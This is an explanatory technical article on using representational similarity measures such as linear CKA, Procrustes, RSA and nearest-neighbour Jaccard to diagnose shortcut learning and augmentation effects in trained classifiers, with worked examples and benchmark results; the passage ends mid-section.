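# Using representational similarity to detect learned shortcuts and robustness to augmentation in trained classifiers

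## What is compared and what the comparison is meant to show

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A final linear layer, the readout, computes each class score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, with a separate set of weights for each class. The model's representation of N inputs is the matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs for those inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

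A similarity measure takes the representations of two models and returns a single number. Each representation is a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Both models must process the same inputs in the same order so that the rows correspond, but they may have different numbers of neurons, and their columns need not correspond.

Such a measure could help an engineer diagnose what a classifier, the candidate model, picked up in training. She trains several reference models under conditions she controls, some with a known property and some without, and checks which of them the candidate resembles. The property might be reliance on a misleading feature of the training data, or robustness to a change such as added noise.

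### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

Photographs of cows usually show grass. A classifier can label them by the animal's shape, a core feature that predicts the label wherever the task comes up, or by the grass, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows that a commercial recognition service gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on a pasture. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

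The same paper measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. A network trained on pictures from ten sites misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from other sites in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate at the other sites was still more than double that at the training sites, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the only cause.

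Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set. If cows stand on grass in the training images, they also do in the test images. A rule based on grass then makes the same predictions on every test image as a rule based on shape, so it has the same accuracy. Even if grass points to the right label on 95% of the test images rather than all of them, a classifier that uses only grass scores 95%, which many developers would be happy with.

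In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. They also describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, in some cases by a metal token visible on the scan, and got reasonable results by using that hospital's pneumonia rate.

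Pictures of cows on beaches would expose a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows. With enough labeled pictures of this kind, the classifier's accuracy on them is more direct evidence than a similarity measure. A similarity measure needs no labels, but it still has to be shown whether it can provide comparable evidence without them.

### Invariance and robustness

An augmentation is a change that developers make to training inputs without changing their labels. For example, they may add noise to some pictures of cows and keep the label, since a cow in a grainy photograph is still a cow. They hope this makes the model less sensitive to noise, which can mean either invariance, where the model's representation stays the same when the input changes in a given way, or robustness, where its predictions stay correct despite the change.

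*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) treats high invariance as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is not sufficient because a network that gives every input the same vector is perfectly invariant but useless. The claim that it is necessary holds only loosely. Noise can change a representation without changing the prediction if the change is in a direction to which the readout gives no weight, or is too small to change the top class. Invariance is therefore evidence of robustness but not proof, and a lack of invariance does not rule robustness out.

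### Linear CKA, worked by hand

The measure that researchers reach for most often is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used. A kernel is a function that scores how alike two vectors are, and CKA allows many choices, but *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) notes that in practice people almost always take the linear kernel, the plain dot product. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought CKA into the comparison of neural networks, define the linear version as follows. Let X and Y be the two representations, after subtracting from each column its mean. Then

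CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator has a second reading that explains what the score measures. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their two rows in X, take the dot product of their two rows in Y, multiply the two, and add up over all pairs. The total is large when the inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

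The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, reordering its neurons or multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change it, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Four images are enough to illustrate the comparison, one for each combination of class (cow or camel) and dot colour (red or blue). One model has a single neuron that encodes the class, and another has a single neuron that encodes the dot colour.

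| Image | Class | Dot | Class model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cow | red | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | cow | blue | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | camel | red | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | camel | blue | −1 | −1 |

Both columns already have a mean of zero. YᵀX is the sum of the products, 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. The two models' features are linearly uncorrelated across these images.

If every cow now has a red dot and every camel a blue one, the class model and the colour model both give (1, 1, −1, −1). YᵀX is 4, its square is 16, and the denominator is 4 · 4 = 16, so CKA is 1. Only the images have changed, not the models, and on these images neither a similarity measure nor test accuracy can detect the shortcut.

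A third model shows a weakness of CKA itself. It has two neurons, one that encodes the class as ±1 and one that encodes the colour as ±0.5. On the four mixed images, its CKA with the class model is 16 / (4 · √17), about 0.97, and its CKA with the colour model is about 0.24. By these scores it is almost a pure class model. But if its readout gives the class neuron a weight of 1 and the colour neuron a weight of 4, the class contributes ±1 to the output and the colour ±2, so the colour decides every prediction.

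### How researchers came to test the measures

Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians described in 1976, and to a congruence coefficient from 1951. The idea of comparing patterns of similarity between inputs came from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species.

Kornblith and colleagues added a test that a similarity measure could fail. They trained ten convolutional image networks of the same design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another ought to be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older technique that looks for correlated combinations of neurons. On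 Transformers, a different type of network, all the measures did reasonably well, so CKA's lead depends on the architecture. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) later used layer matching as a validity test. Passing it is only modest evidence that a measure is useful for diagnosis, because a measure can distinguish layer 3 from layer 7 but fail to distinguish a cow detector from a grass detector at the same layer.

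Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should be sensitive to differences that affect what a model can do and specific enough to ignore those that don't. To test sensitivity, they took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, the directions along which the representation varies, starting with the least important. They measured how many components they had to delete before the distance from the original representation exceeded the distance between two models that differ only in their random seed. For CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation had dropped from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. They explained that the directions of largest variance dominate CKA, which is also why the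 half-strength colour neuron had little effect on it.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, crossed the threshold at about 85%. Ding and colleagues found it the most consistent performer overall, but it does not always rank above linear CKA. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports a similar deletion test in which, for one layer of an image network, linear CKA had a rank correlation of 0.66 and Procrustes had 0.51.

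Another of their experiments comes close to diagnosing a shortcut from representations. It used 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their final training stage. The models performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a test set that catches models relying on a lexical heuristic. Ding and colleagues took the best of these models as the reference and checked whether distance from it, computed on ordinary sentences, correlated with the gap in accuracy. Distance was a moderate but usable signal, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. They also tested 100 image networks that differed only by seed on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and changed contrast. There, distance had almost no relationship with robustness, with average correlations of 0.06 and 0.04.

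*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest benchmark of this kind so far, applies six tests to 24 similarity measures on graph, language and image models. It sorts earlier work by where the ground truth comes from. Ding and colleagues grounded similarity by prediction, on the assumption that if two models behave differently, their representations should differ too. However, the difference in behaviour may arise in the readout rather than the representation. Kornblith and colleagues grounded similarity by design, building groups of models such that a good measure should score two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. This approach depends on whether the models in a group really have the property the group is named for.

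The two tests that matter most for diagnosis, on shortcuts and on augmentation, use models trained to differ in known ways. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models, varying the reliability of the shortcut or the amount of augmentation between groups, and confirmed from the models' accuracy that the groups behaved differently. They scored each similarity measure by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when every same-group pair ranks as more similar than every different-group pair. The results depend heavily on the kind of model. In the shortcut test, linear CKA scored 1.00 on an 18-layer image network but only 0.38 on BERT models that classify film reviews, where a random ordering would score about 0.29 because 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group.

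### Testing a measure and diagnosing a model

Klabunde and colleagues trained every model themselves, so they know which group each one belongs to. They evaluate a similarity measure by checking whether its scores recover those groups. A diagnosis instead assumes that the measure is good and uses it to infer the group of a model whose training is unknown.

A measure must succeed at the first task before it can be used for the second. If it cannot separate shortcut models from others when the answer is known, a candidate's resemblance to either group is uninformative. But success at the first task is not sufficient, because the benchmark only compares models that belong to one of its groups, and a candidate may belong to none. Suppose that the pictures with red dots in the four-image example are also the ones taken in daylight. A model that encodes daylight then gives (1, −1, 1, −1), exactly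 like the colour model, and its CKA with the colour reference is 1. The score is accurate, but the engineer wrongly concludes that her candidate relies on the dot because she assumes that only colour could produce that score.

Klabunde and colleagues planted a coloured dot in their training pictures and trained image models at five degrees of correlation between dot and label, then dropped two of the degrees because those models did not behave distinctly enough from the rest. Dropping them is reasonable in a test of similarity measures, which needs a clear ground truth, but a real-world classifier may well fall between the remaining groups. They also concede that they cannot fully control what a model learns, and that two models with identical behaviour may still work differently inside.

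The benchmark computes representations on unaltered test inputs, so a high score on the augmentation test means that training with noise detectably changes how a model represents clean images. It does not mean that the measure has gauged invariance. Nanda and colleagues found that two networks can have similar representations on ordinary inputs without sharing the same invariances. Two ordinarily trained image networks that differed only in their starting weights had a CKA of 0.967 on the usual inputs. The researchers then searched for altered inputs that the first network represented almost exactly like the originals, and used CKA to check whether the second network's representation also stayed the same. That score averaged only about 0.6. For two networks with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors, it was about 0.94, although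 their CKA on the usual inputs was slightly lower than that of the ordinary pair.

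## Choosing the comparison inputs and the layer

Nanda and colleagues found that how similar two models appear can depend on the images used to compare them. An engineer therefore has to choose inputs that suit the particular difference between models she wants to detect, and decide which layer's outputs to compare.

### Inputs for detecting a shortcut

To find out whether a candidate relies on a shortcut, she needs inputs on which the shortcut and the core features are unrelated. If every cow has a red dot and every camel a blue one, as in the second version of the four-image example, a class model and a colour model have a CKA of 1. A partial correlation causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose that half the pictures show cows, and that in each class a share p of the dots has the colour that goes with the animal. The correlation between class and colour is then 2p − 1, and the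 CKA between a one-neuron class model and a one-neuron colour model is its square:

CKA = (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.95 the score is 0.81, although the two models use entirely different features. It falls to 0.25 at p = 0.75 and to 0 at p = 0.5. At p = 0, where every dot has the wrong colour, it returns to 1, because with two classes a dot that is always wrong identifies the class as reliably as one that is always right. The dot colours therefore have to be random rather than always wrong. Klabunde and colleagues allowed for the same effect in their training data. The shortcut rate is the share of training examples on which the planted shortcut points to the correct label. For film reviews, which are either positive or negative, the lowest rate they used was 55.8%, the share of the larger class.

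For the comparison, every model received the same fixed test set with randomly drawn shortcuts planted on it. This matters because, if each model received its own random dots, two models that both rely on the dot would get different dot colours for the same picture, and their representations would look unrelated.

Random dots show whether a model follows the dot or the animal when the two conflict, but they show less about how it behaves on ordinary data, where dot and class mostly agree. If most of the pictures are clear, a model that uses the dot only when the animal is hard to recognize would look much like a model that never uses it.

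The bigger difficulty is that the engineer can randomize a shortcut only if she knows what it is and can change it without changing anything else. This is easy for a dot, and she needs no labels because she can pick its colour at random without knowing what the picture shows. For grass, she would have to paste animals onto other backgrounds, which leaves edges that a network may respond to, or collect photographs of cows in unusual places.

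### Inputs for detecting the effect of augmentation

For the augmentation test, Klabunde and colleagues left the comparison inputs unaltered. This is a sensible choice because a model that never encountered noise in training is likely to make many errors on noisy images, and that alone would make its representation differ from that of a noise-trained model. Both models should do reasonably well on clean images, so a measure that distinguishes them there has detected a subtler effect of the training. The engineer can also use the test set she already has.

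However, comparing models on clean inputs can't measure invariance itself. It also introduces a confound, because training with noise lowered accuracy on the noise-free pictures that Klabunde and colleagues used to validate the groups. A measure could therefore separate the groups because some models are worse at the task, without detecting robustness.

Comparing models on noisy inputs would reveal differences in robustness, provided that every model receives the same noise on the same picture. However, low similarity would be harder to interpret, since two models that both fail on noisy pictures may fail in different ways.

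### Why the last hidden layer

Klabunde and colleagues used the last hidden layer for both tests because the predictions come directly from it. They establish that a group of models relies on the dot by showing that accuracy drops when the dots become random. The readout computes predictions only from the last hidden layer, so the information that produced the drop must be there, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

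The inference does not work for an earlier layer. A model that ignores the dot may still represent its colour halfway through and discard it only in later layers, so models with and without the shortcut could have similar representations at that depth. A measure that scored them as similar would be correct, but the benchmark would count this as a failure. To extend the tests to other layers, Klabunde and colleagues suggest training a probe (a simple classifier) on a layer's output and checking whether it shows the same pattern of behaviour as the full model.

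The last hidden layer can still contain information that the readout doesn't use. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder, such as the readout, reveals a single projection of a representation, whereas the full matrix of distances between inputs captures the information available to any linear projection. Measures such as CKA use the full matrix, so a feature the readout doesn't use can affect the score.

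### Neural collapse

This layer's closeness to the predictions also has a drawback. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers that continue training after they have stopped making errors on the training data. As training went on, the last-layer vectors of all training inputs in a class converged on the class mean. The class means moved towards a symmetric arrangement with equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the readout's weights lined up with these means. The paper calls this neural collapse.

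If collapse were complete, a similarity measure would reflect only the labels. With K equally frequent classes, the cosine between two rows would be 1 for inputs of the same class and −1/(K − 1) for inputs of different classes. Linear CKA depends only on the dot products between rows, up to an overall scale, and these would be the same in every fully collapsed model. So two such models would have a CKA of exactly 1 on their shared training data, even if one had learned to recognize the animals and the other the dots.

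Suppose that collapse extends to the comparison inputs, so that the representation of each input lands on the mean of whichever class the model predicts. If the dots are random, a core model classifies the pictures by animal, a shortcut model classifies them by dot, and the CKA between the two models is about 0. A model that predicts from the dot on a random share q of the pictures and from the animal on the rest has a CKA of (1 − q)² with the core model, or 0.49 if q is 0.3. On ordinary test pictures, where dot and animal agree, all of these models predict the same classes and have a CKA of 1 with each other.

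Complete collapse makes accurate classifiers look alike whatever features they use, but only on inputs where their predictions agree. It also makes the comparison redundant, because CKA would then be a function of the two lists of predicted classes, which the engineer could compare directly. The representations add information only to the extent that collapse is incomplete.

Collapse often seems to be incomplete, which helps the method. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to test data for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The benchmark's comparison pictures are also test pictures that the models did not see in training. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) adds that collapse is a matter of degree, beginning before training errors reach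 zero and continuing gradually afterwards. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers have linked collapse to overparameterization (having more parameters than fitting the data requires), the training loss and the optimization process.

This affects how the engineer should train her reference models. If she stops them early but the candidate has trained for much longer, the candidate may differ from all of them simply because it has collapsed further. The benchmark's own models probably also differ in how far they have collapsed, because Klabunde and colleagues trained their image networks for 200 or 300 passes through the data but fine-tuned BERT for only three to ten, keeping the version with the best validation performance.

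The benchmark results suggest that collapse did not erase the differences the benchmark was meant to detect. On the 18-layer image network, linear CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly, but with random dots it would do so even under complete collapse. The augmentation test is more informative because its pictures are clean. On that test, CKA had an AUPRC of 0.90, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one model with those in another, had 0.98. Some of this separation may still come from the predictions, since the groups differ in accuracy on clean pictures.

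### Getting one row per input

Most convolutional image networks apply global average pooling just before the readout, which averages each feature over all positions in the picture. This gives one vector per picture, which is the readout's exact input, so the last hidden layer needs no further processing.

Earlier layers are harder to compare because they have a separate vector for each position. Treating positions as extra columns makes the matrix very wide. For example, 512 features on a 7 by 7 grid give 25,088 columns. Treating positions as extra rows assumes that the same position means the same thing in both models. In a separate test comparing layers, Klabunde and colleagues had to use both methods, along with averaging and subsampling, and they call the result suboptimal.

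Layer width matters because some measures need more inputs than neurons. With as many neurons as inputs, a weighted sum of one model's neurons can usually reproduce the activations of any neuron in the other model exactly, so linear regression would find perfect similarity between unrelated models. Klabunde and colleagues used 5,000 pictures from the 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the last hidden layer of the 18-layer network has 512 neurons. The margin is much smaller for film reviews, with 872 validation sentences and 768 neurons in BERT. More inputs would help, but the running time of many measures grows with the square of the number of inputs.

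Transformers produce one vector for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. BERT and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares its weights across layers, add a classification token to each input, and the readout uses only that token's vector. Klabunde and colleagues argue that this vector should therefore contain all the relevant information. They also tested the mean of all the token vectors, which gives the other tokens a direct influence. Using every token as a separate row would give long texts more weight than short ones.

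The table compares the two options in the shortcut test for three measures: linear CKA, orthogonal Procrustes and Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. The sentence-pair task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All figures are AUPRC, and a random ordering would score about 0.29.

| Model and task | CKA, class. token | CKA, mean | Procrustes, class. token | Procrustes, mean | Jaccard, class. token | Jaccard, mean |
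|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ALBERT, film reviews | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| ALBERT, sentence pairs | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

For BERT, using the classification token gave a better score than averaging all tokens for 19 of the 24 measures on each task. For ALBERT, it did better in 16 of 23 valid comparisons on film reviews, but on sentence pairs each option did better in 11. But averaging BERT's tokens raised the score of projection-weighted CCA on sentence pairs from 0.56 to 0.83, the highest of any measure for that model and task.

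The classification token is the sensible default because the reason for using the last hidden layer is its direct link to the predictions, and averaging over tokens weakens that link. In models without a classification token, the equivalent is the vector the prediction is computed from. For SmolLM2, a language model that predicts the next token, Klabunde and colleagues used the final token of the input. Linear CKA then scored 0.94 on sentence pairs and 0.87 on film reviews, far better than for BERT, so the low scores in the table are not typical of all language models.

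Residual connections can also cause errors. They add a block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layers inside the block. A representation taken from inside the block would miss that part, so Klabunde and colleagues extracted representations only after complete blocks.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two models may also look alike because they process the same inputs. Two nearly identical photographs of a snowfield will produce similar vectors in almost any network, including one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on the first layer of an 18-layer image network, using 20 CIFAR-10 pictures. Two random networks, made by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one, had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version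 of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

Their correction removes the part of the similarity that the inputs explain. Let K be the matrix of similarities between inputs in a model's representation, and K⁰ the same matrix computed from the raw inputs. They replace K with

K′ = K − αK⁰

where α is the number that makes the remainder K′ as small as possible. They do this for both models, adjust the remainders so that they are valid kernels, and compute CKA from them. The score of the random pair fell to 0.43 and that of the related pair to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order.

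The correction helps less in deeper layers. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, expecting them to have similar early features. For each of eight blocks, they counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth block, either none or 28% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how they generated the random networks, while all of them did with the corrected version. In the fifth block, at most 4% did with the corrected version, and in the last two blocks none did with either version.

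They suggest that the deep layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that the correction assumes the influence of the inputs is additive, which may not be true in deep layers. Subtracting the similarities in the previous layer instead worked better in deep layers, but it discards information that the comparison needs. The correction also did little to improve predictions of robustness. Across 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the average rank correlation between dissimilarity and the accuracy gap on corrupted pictures rose from 0.139 to 0.145. There is little reason to expect the correction to fix a diagnosis based on the last hidden layer.

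Correlated features in the inputs are a more serious problem for that layer. Two features may occur together, as the dots and the daylight did in the first section. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues studied this problem in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They used RSA to compare image networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, on 3,200 pictures in eight categories. Some of the networks had been trained on pictures with a planted confound. When the comparison pictures also contained the confound, these networks could match or exceed the score of a normally trained one, depending on the training condition. Scores for individual pictures were low in all three conditions when the comparison pictures did not contain it. The monkeys had not learned the planted feature, so a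 high score was not evidence that the network and the brain used the same features.

*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a workshop paper by the same group, argues more generally that two systems that classify objects differently can easily have high RSA scores. The argument also applies to CKA. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to one of RSA's comparison methods if the measurement noise is independent and identically distributed. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) makes a similar case against scoring networks by how well they predict brain activity.

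As a remedy, Dujmovic and colleagues recommend studies that manipulate the pictures in theoretically motivated ways. Random dots are one such manipulation, but they only remove the correlation between the dot and everything else. If the engineer also suspects daylight, she has to vary daylight separately.

van den Bosch and colleagues, among them Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who introduced RSA, treat the choice of inputs as a statistical problem. In their view, researchers usually want conclusions that hold for new inputs as well as new subjects, and should always report which kind of generalization they tested. One method is the bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the inputs. This shows whether a handful of pictures decides the result. It is no protection against a confound, however, because if red dots and daylight coincide in every picture, they coincide in every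 resample.

Resampling also can't show whether the result would hold on a different dataset. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) measured how the similarities between models vary with the set of inputs. The consistency of these similarities across datasets depended strongly on the training objective, and was higher for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than for image classifiers. Because this method compares classifiers, its results may be less likely to hold on other datasets. The link between the models' similarity and their behavior on a task also varied with the dataset, and was strongest for datasets from a single domain.

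The engineer should therefore take her comparison inputs from the candidate's task rather than from a broad mixture of images, and repeat the comparison on a second set collected separately. If the candidate resembles the shortcut models on one set and the core models on the other, she can't conclude from the comparison whether it relies on the shortcut.

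## Choosing and computing a similarity measure

After choosing the inputs and the layer, the engineer has to choose a similarity measure. The 24 measures that Klabunde and colleagues tested differ mainly in which changes to a representation leave the score the same. By using a measure, she assumes that the changes it ignores have no meaning, so she should know what they are before she trusts it.

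Rotating a representation X means multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix Q. If we also rotate the readout's weights w to match, every class score stays the same, because (XQ)(Qᵀw) = Xw. Two models whose representations differ only by a rotation can therefore make identical predictions, so it is reasonable for a similarity measure to treat those representations as identical.

The same algebra works for any invertible matrix A, since (XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw, even if A stretches one direction a thousandfold. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not ignore such changes, because measures that ignore them fail on wide layers in the same way as linear regression. The changes also matter in practice, because the readout needs very large weights to use a very faint direction, and weight decay, a common training penalty, discourages large weights. A feature's strength is therefore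 some evidence of whether the readout uses it, but not proof, since the weaker colour neuron decided every prediction in the four-image example.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Alignment measures fit one representation to the other and score what is left over. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections in the fit. The engineer subtracts each column's mean, divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, and computes

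d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*)

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q, and ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values of XᵀY measure how strongly the two representations vary together along each of their best-matched directions. The distance is 0 if one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and √2, about 1.41, if the two are linearly unrelated.

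The singular values give the measure directly, without a search for Q. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of inputs, but with the cube of the number of neurons. If one model has fewer neurons than the other, an analyst can add columns of zeros to its matrix.

Procrustes and linear CKA ignore the same changes: rotation, reflection, reordered neurons, a constant shift of all rows and a change of overall scale. They differ in how they weight the singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes uses their sum, while the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, so a direction with a tenth of the strongest singular value counts a tenth as much in Procrustes but only a hundredth as much in CKA. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that Procrustes crossed their threshold earlier than CKA when they deleted components from BERT.

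The model with a full-strength class neuron and a half-strength colour neuron had a CKA of 0.97 with the class model and 0.24 with the colour model. The corresponding nuclear norms are 0.89 and 0.45, which give Procrustes distances of 0.46 and 1.05. The colour neuron affects Procrustes distance more than it affects CKA, but the model still looks much closer to the class model.

The benchmark also includes an angular version of Procrustes, which takes the arccosine of the same nuclear norm. Both versions always rank model pairs in the same order, so their agreement provides no additional evidence.

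### Representational similarity analysis

RSA avoids fitting altogether by comparing each model's inputs with one another. In the version that Klabunde and colleagues used, she first computes, within each model, the Pearson correlation between every pair of rows. This gives an N by N matrix S for one model and S′ for the other. Both are symmetric, so she keeps only the N(N − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal and correlates the two lists by rank:

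RSA(X, Y) = Spearman(lower triangle of S, lower triangle of S′)

No preprocessing is necessary. The score is 1 if both models rank all pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order. Only the ranking matters, so changes that preserve the order don't affect the score. Multiplying a row by a positive number or adding a constant to all its entries also has no effect, because the Pearson correlation removes both.

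RSA with Pearson correlation is sensitive to rotation because the correlation subtracts each row's mean over the neurons, and a rotation can change that mean. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, but a rotation can turn them into (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6, whose correlation is 0. By the readout argument, this sensitivity is a drawback. Using Euclidean distances between rows instead of correlations avoids it.

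Studies use different correlations, so an "RSA score" means little unless the correlation is specified. The benchmark's ImageNet test uses 5,000 pictures, 50 from each of 100 classes. Fewer than 1% of the 12,497,500 possible pairs contain two pictures of the same class, so RSA mostly compares how the models arrange the classes relative to one another.

### Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity

Neighbourhood measures look at the opposite end of the scale. For each input i, the engineer lists the k inputs whose rows have the highest cosine similarity to its own, once in each model. Call these sets A(i) and B(i). The Jaccard similarity is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union, averaged over all inputs:

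J(X, Y) = (1/N) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / |A(i) ∪ B(i)|

Klabunde and colleagues used k = 10. A small example uses k = 2 and six pictures, three of cows and three of camels, each with a red or blue dot. A core model places pictures of the same animal close together, while a shortcut model groups them by dot colour.

| Picture | Neighbours in core model | Neighbours in shortcut model | Overlap / union |
|---|---|---|---|
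| 1: cow, red | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1/3 |
| 2: cow, red | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1/3 |
| 3: cow, blue | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| 4: camel, red | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 5: camel, blue | 4, 6 | 3, 6 | 1/3 |
| 6: camel, blue | 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 1/3 |

The average is 4/18, or 0.22, which is below the 0.30 that two models would average if they chose neighbours at random from so few pictures. With 5,000 pictures and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.001. The score also isn't proportional to the number of shared neighbours. A picture that shares five of its ten neighbours gets 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 0.5.

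Jaccard similarity is unaffected by rotation, the length of each row, and changes beyond the tenth neighbour. A model could move all its cow pictures much further from its camel pictures without changing the score. Shifting all rows by the same vector can change the score, because it changes the angles between them.

If two models predict the same classes and both show complete neural collapse, their CKA is 1. In each model, all pictures of a class lie at the same point except for tiny irregularities, which determine which ten of the other 49 pictures in the class are a picture's nearest neighbours. If these irregularities were unrelated between the two models, their Jaccard similarity would be about 0.12. Two models with high CKA and low Jaccard similarity may therefore have no differences that matter to the task.

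The table compares these measures with linear CKA. The times are the benchmark's averages, in seconds per comparison. They mix different experiments and machines, so only large differences mean much.

| Measure | Preprocessing | Changes ignored | 18-layer image network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | center columns, scale matrix to norm 1 | rotation, shift, overall scale | 0.25 | 0.79 |
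| Linear CKA | center columns | rotation, shift, overall scale | 5.2 | 0.11 |
| RSA (Pearson, Spearman) | none | reordered neurons, scale and mean of each row, order-preserving changes to the similarities | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Jaccard, k = 10 | none | rotation, length of each row, everything beyond the nearest neighbours | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Comparing a candidate with 15 reference models takes a few minutes at most with any of these measures. Memory is rarely a problem at the last hidden layer either, since 5,000 rows of 512 numbers take up about 10 megabytes. For wide early layers, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) introduced a version of CKA that processes the inputs in small batches instead of keeping all activations in memory.

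### The remaining families

Measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) find the weighted sum of each model's neurons that makes the two sums correlate as highly as possible, then find further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Plain CCA averages these correlations, and its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either representation. Singular-value CCA first discards the lowest-variance directions, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the representation. Numerical errors sometimes kept the reference implementation of projection-weighted CCA from returning a score on the benchmark's models.

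Topological measures build a graph for each representation by connecting nearby inputs, then compare the shapes of the two graphs. They are slow to compute. The IMD score, which compares how heat would spread through each graph, took an average of 742 seconds per comparison on the 18-layer image network and more than an hour on a 101-layer one. Representation topology divergence, which tracks how inputs join into clusters as the distance threshold rises, took 14 seconds on the 18-layer network but almost five minutes on BERT.

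Measures based on summary statistics reduce each representation to one number, such as the average length of its rows or how evenly the rows spread over a sphere, and compare two representations by the difference. They are mostly quick to compute, but they don't use the correspondence between the two models' rows. If one model put cows where the other put camels and vice versa, the difference could still be 0. A small difference is therefore very weak evidence that two models use the same features. A large difference can be informative. For example, the difference in concentricity (the average cosine between each row and the mean row) separated BERT models that had memorized random labels from others almost perfectly.

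### When scale carries information

Two of the benchmark's measures differ in only one preprocessing step, and comparing them shows how much that step can matter. Orthogonal Procrustes scales each matrix to norm 1, while the Procrustes size-and-shape distance leaves the scale unchanged.

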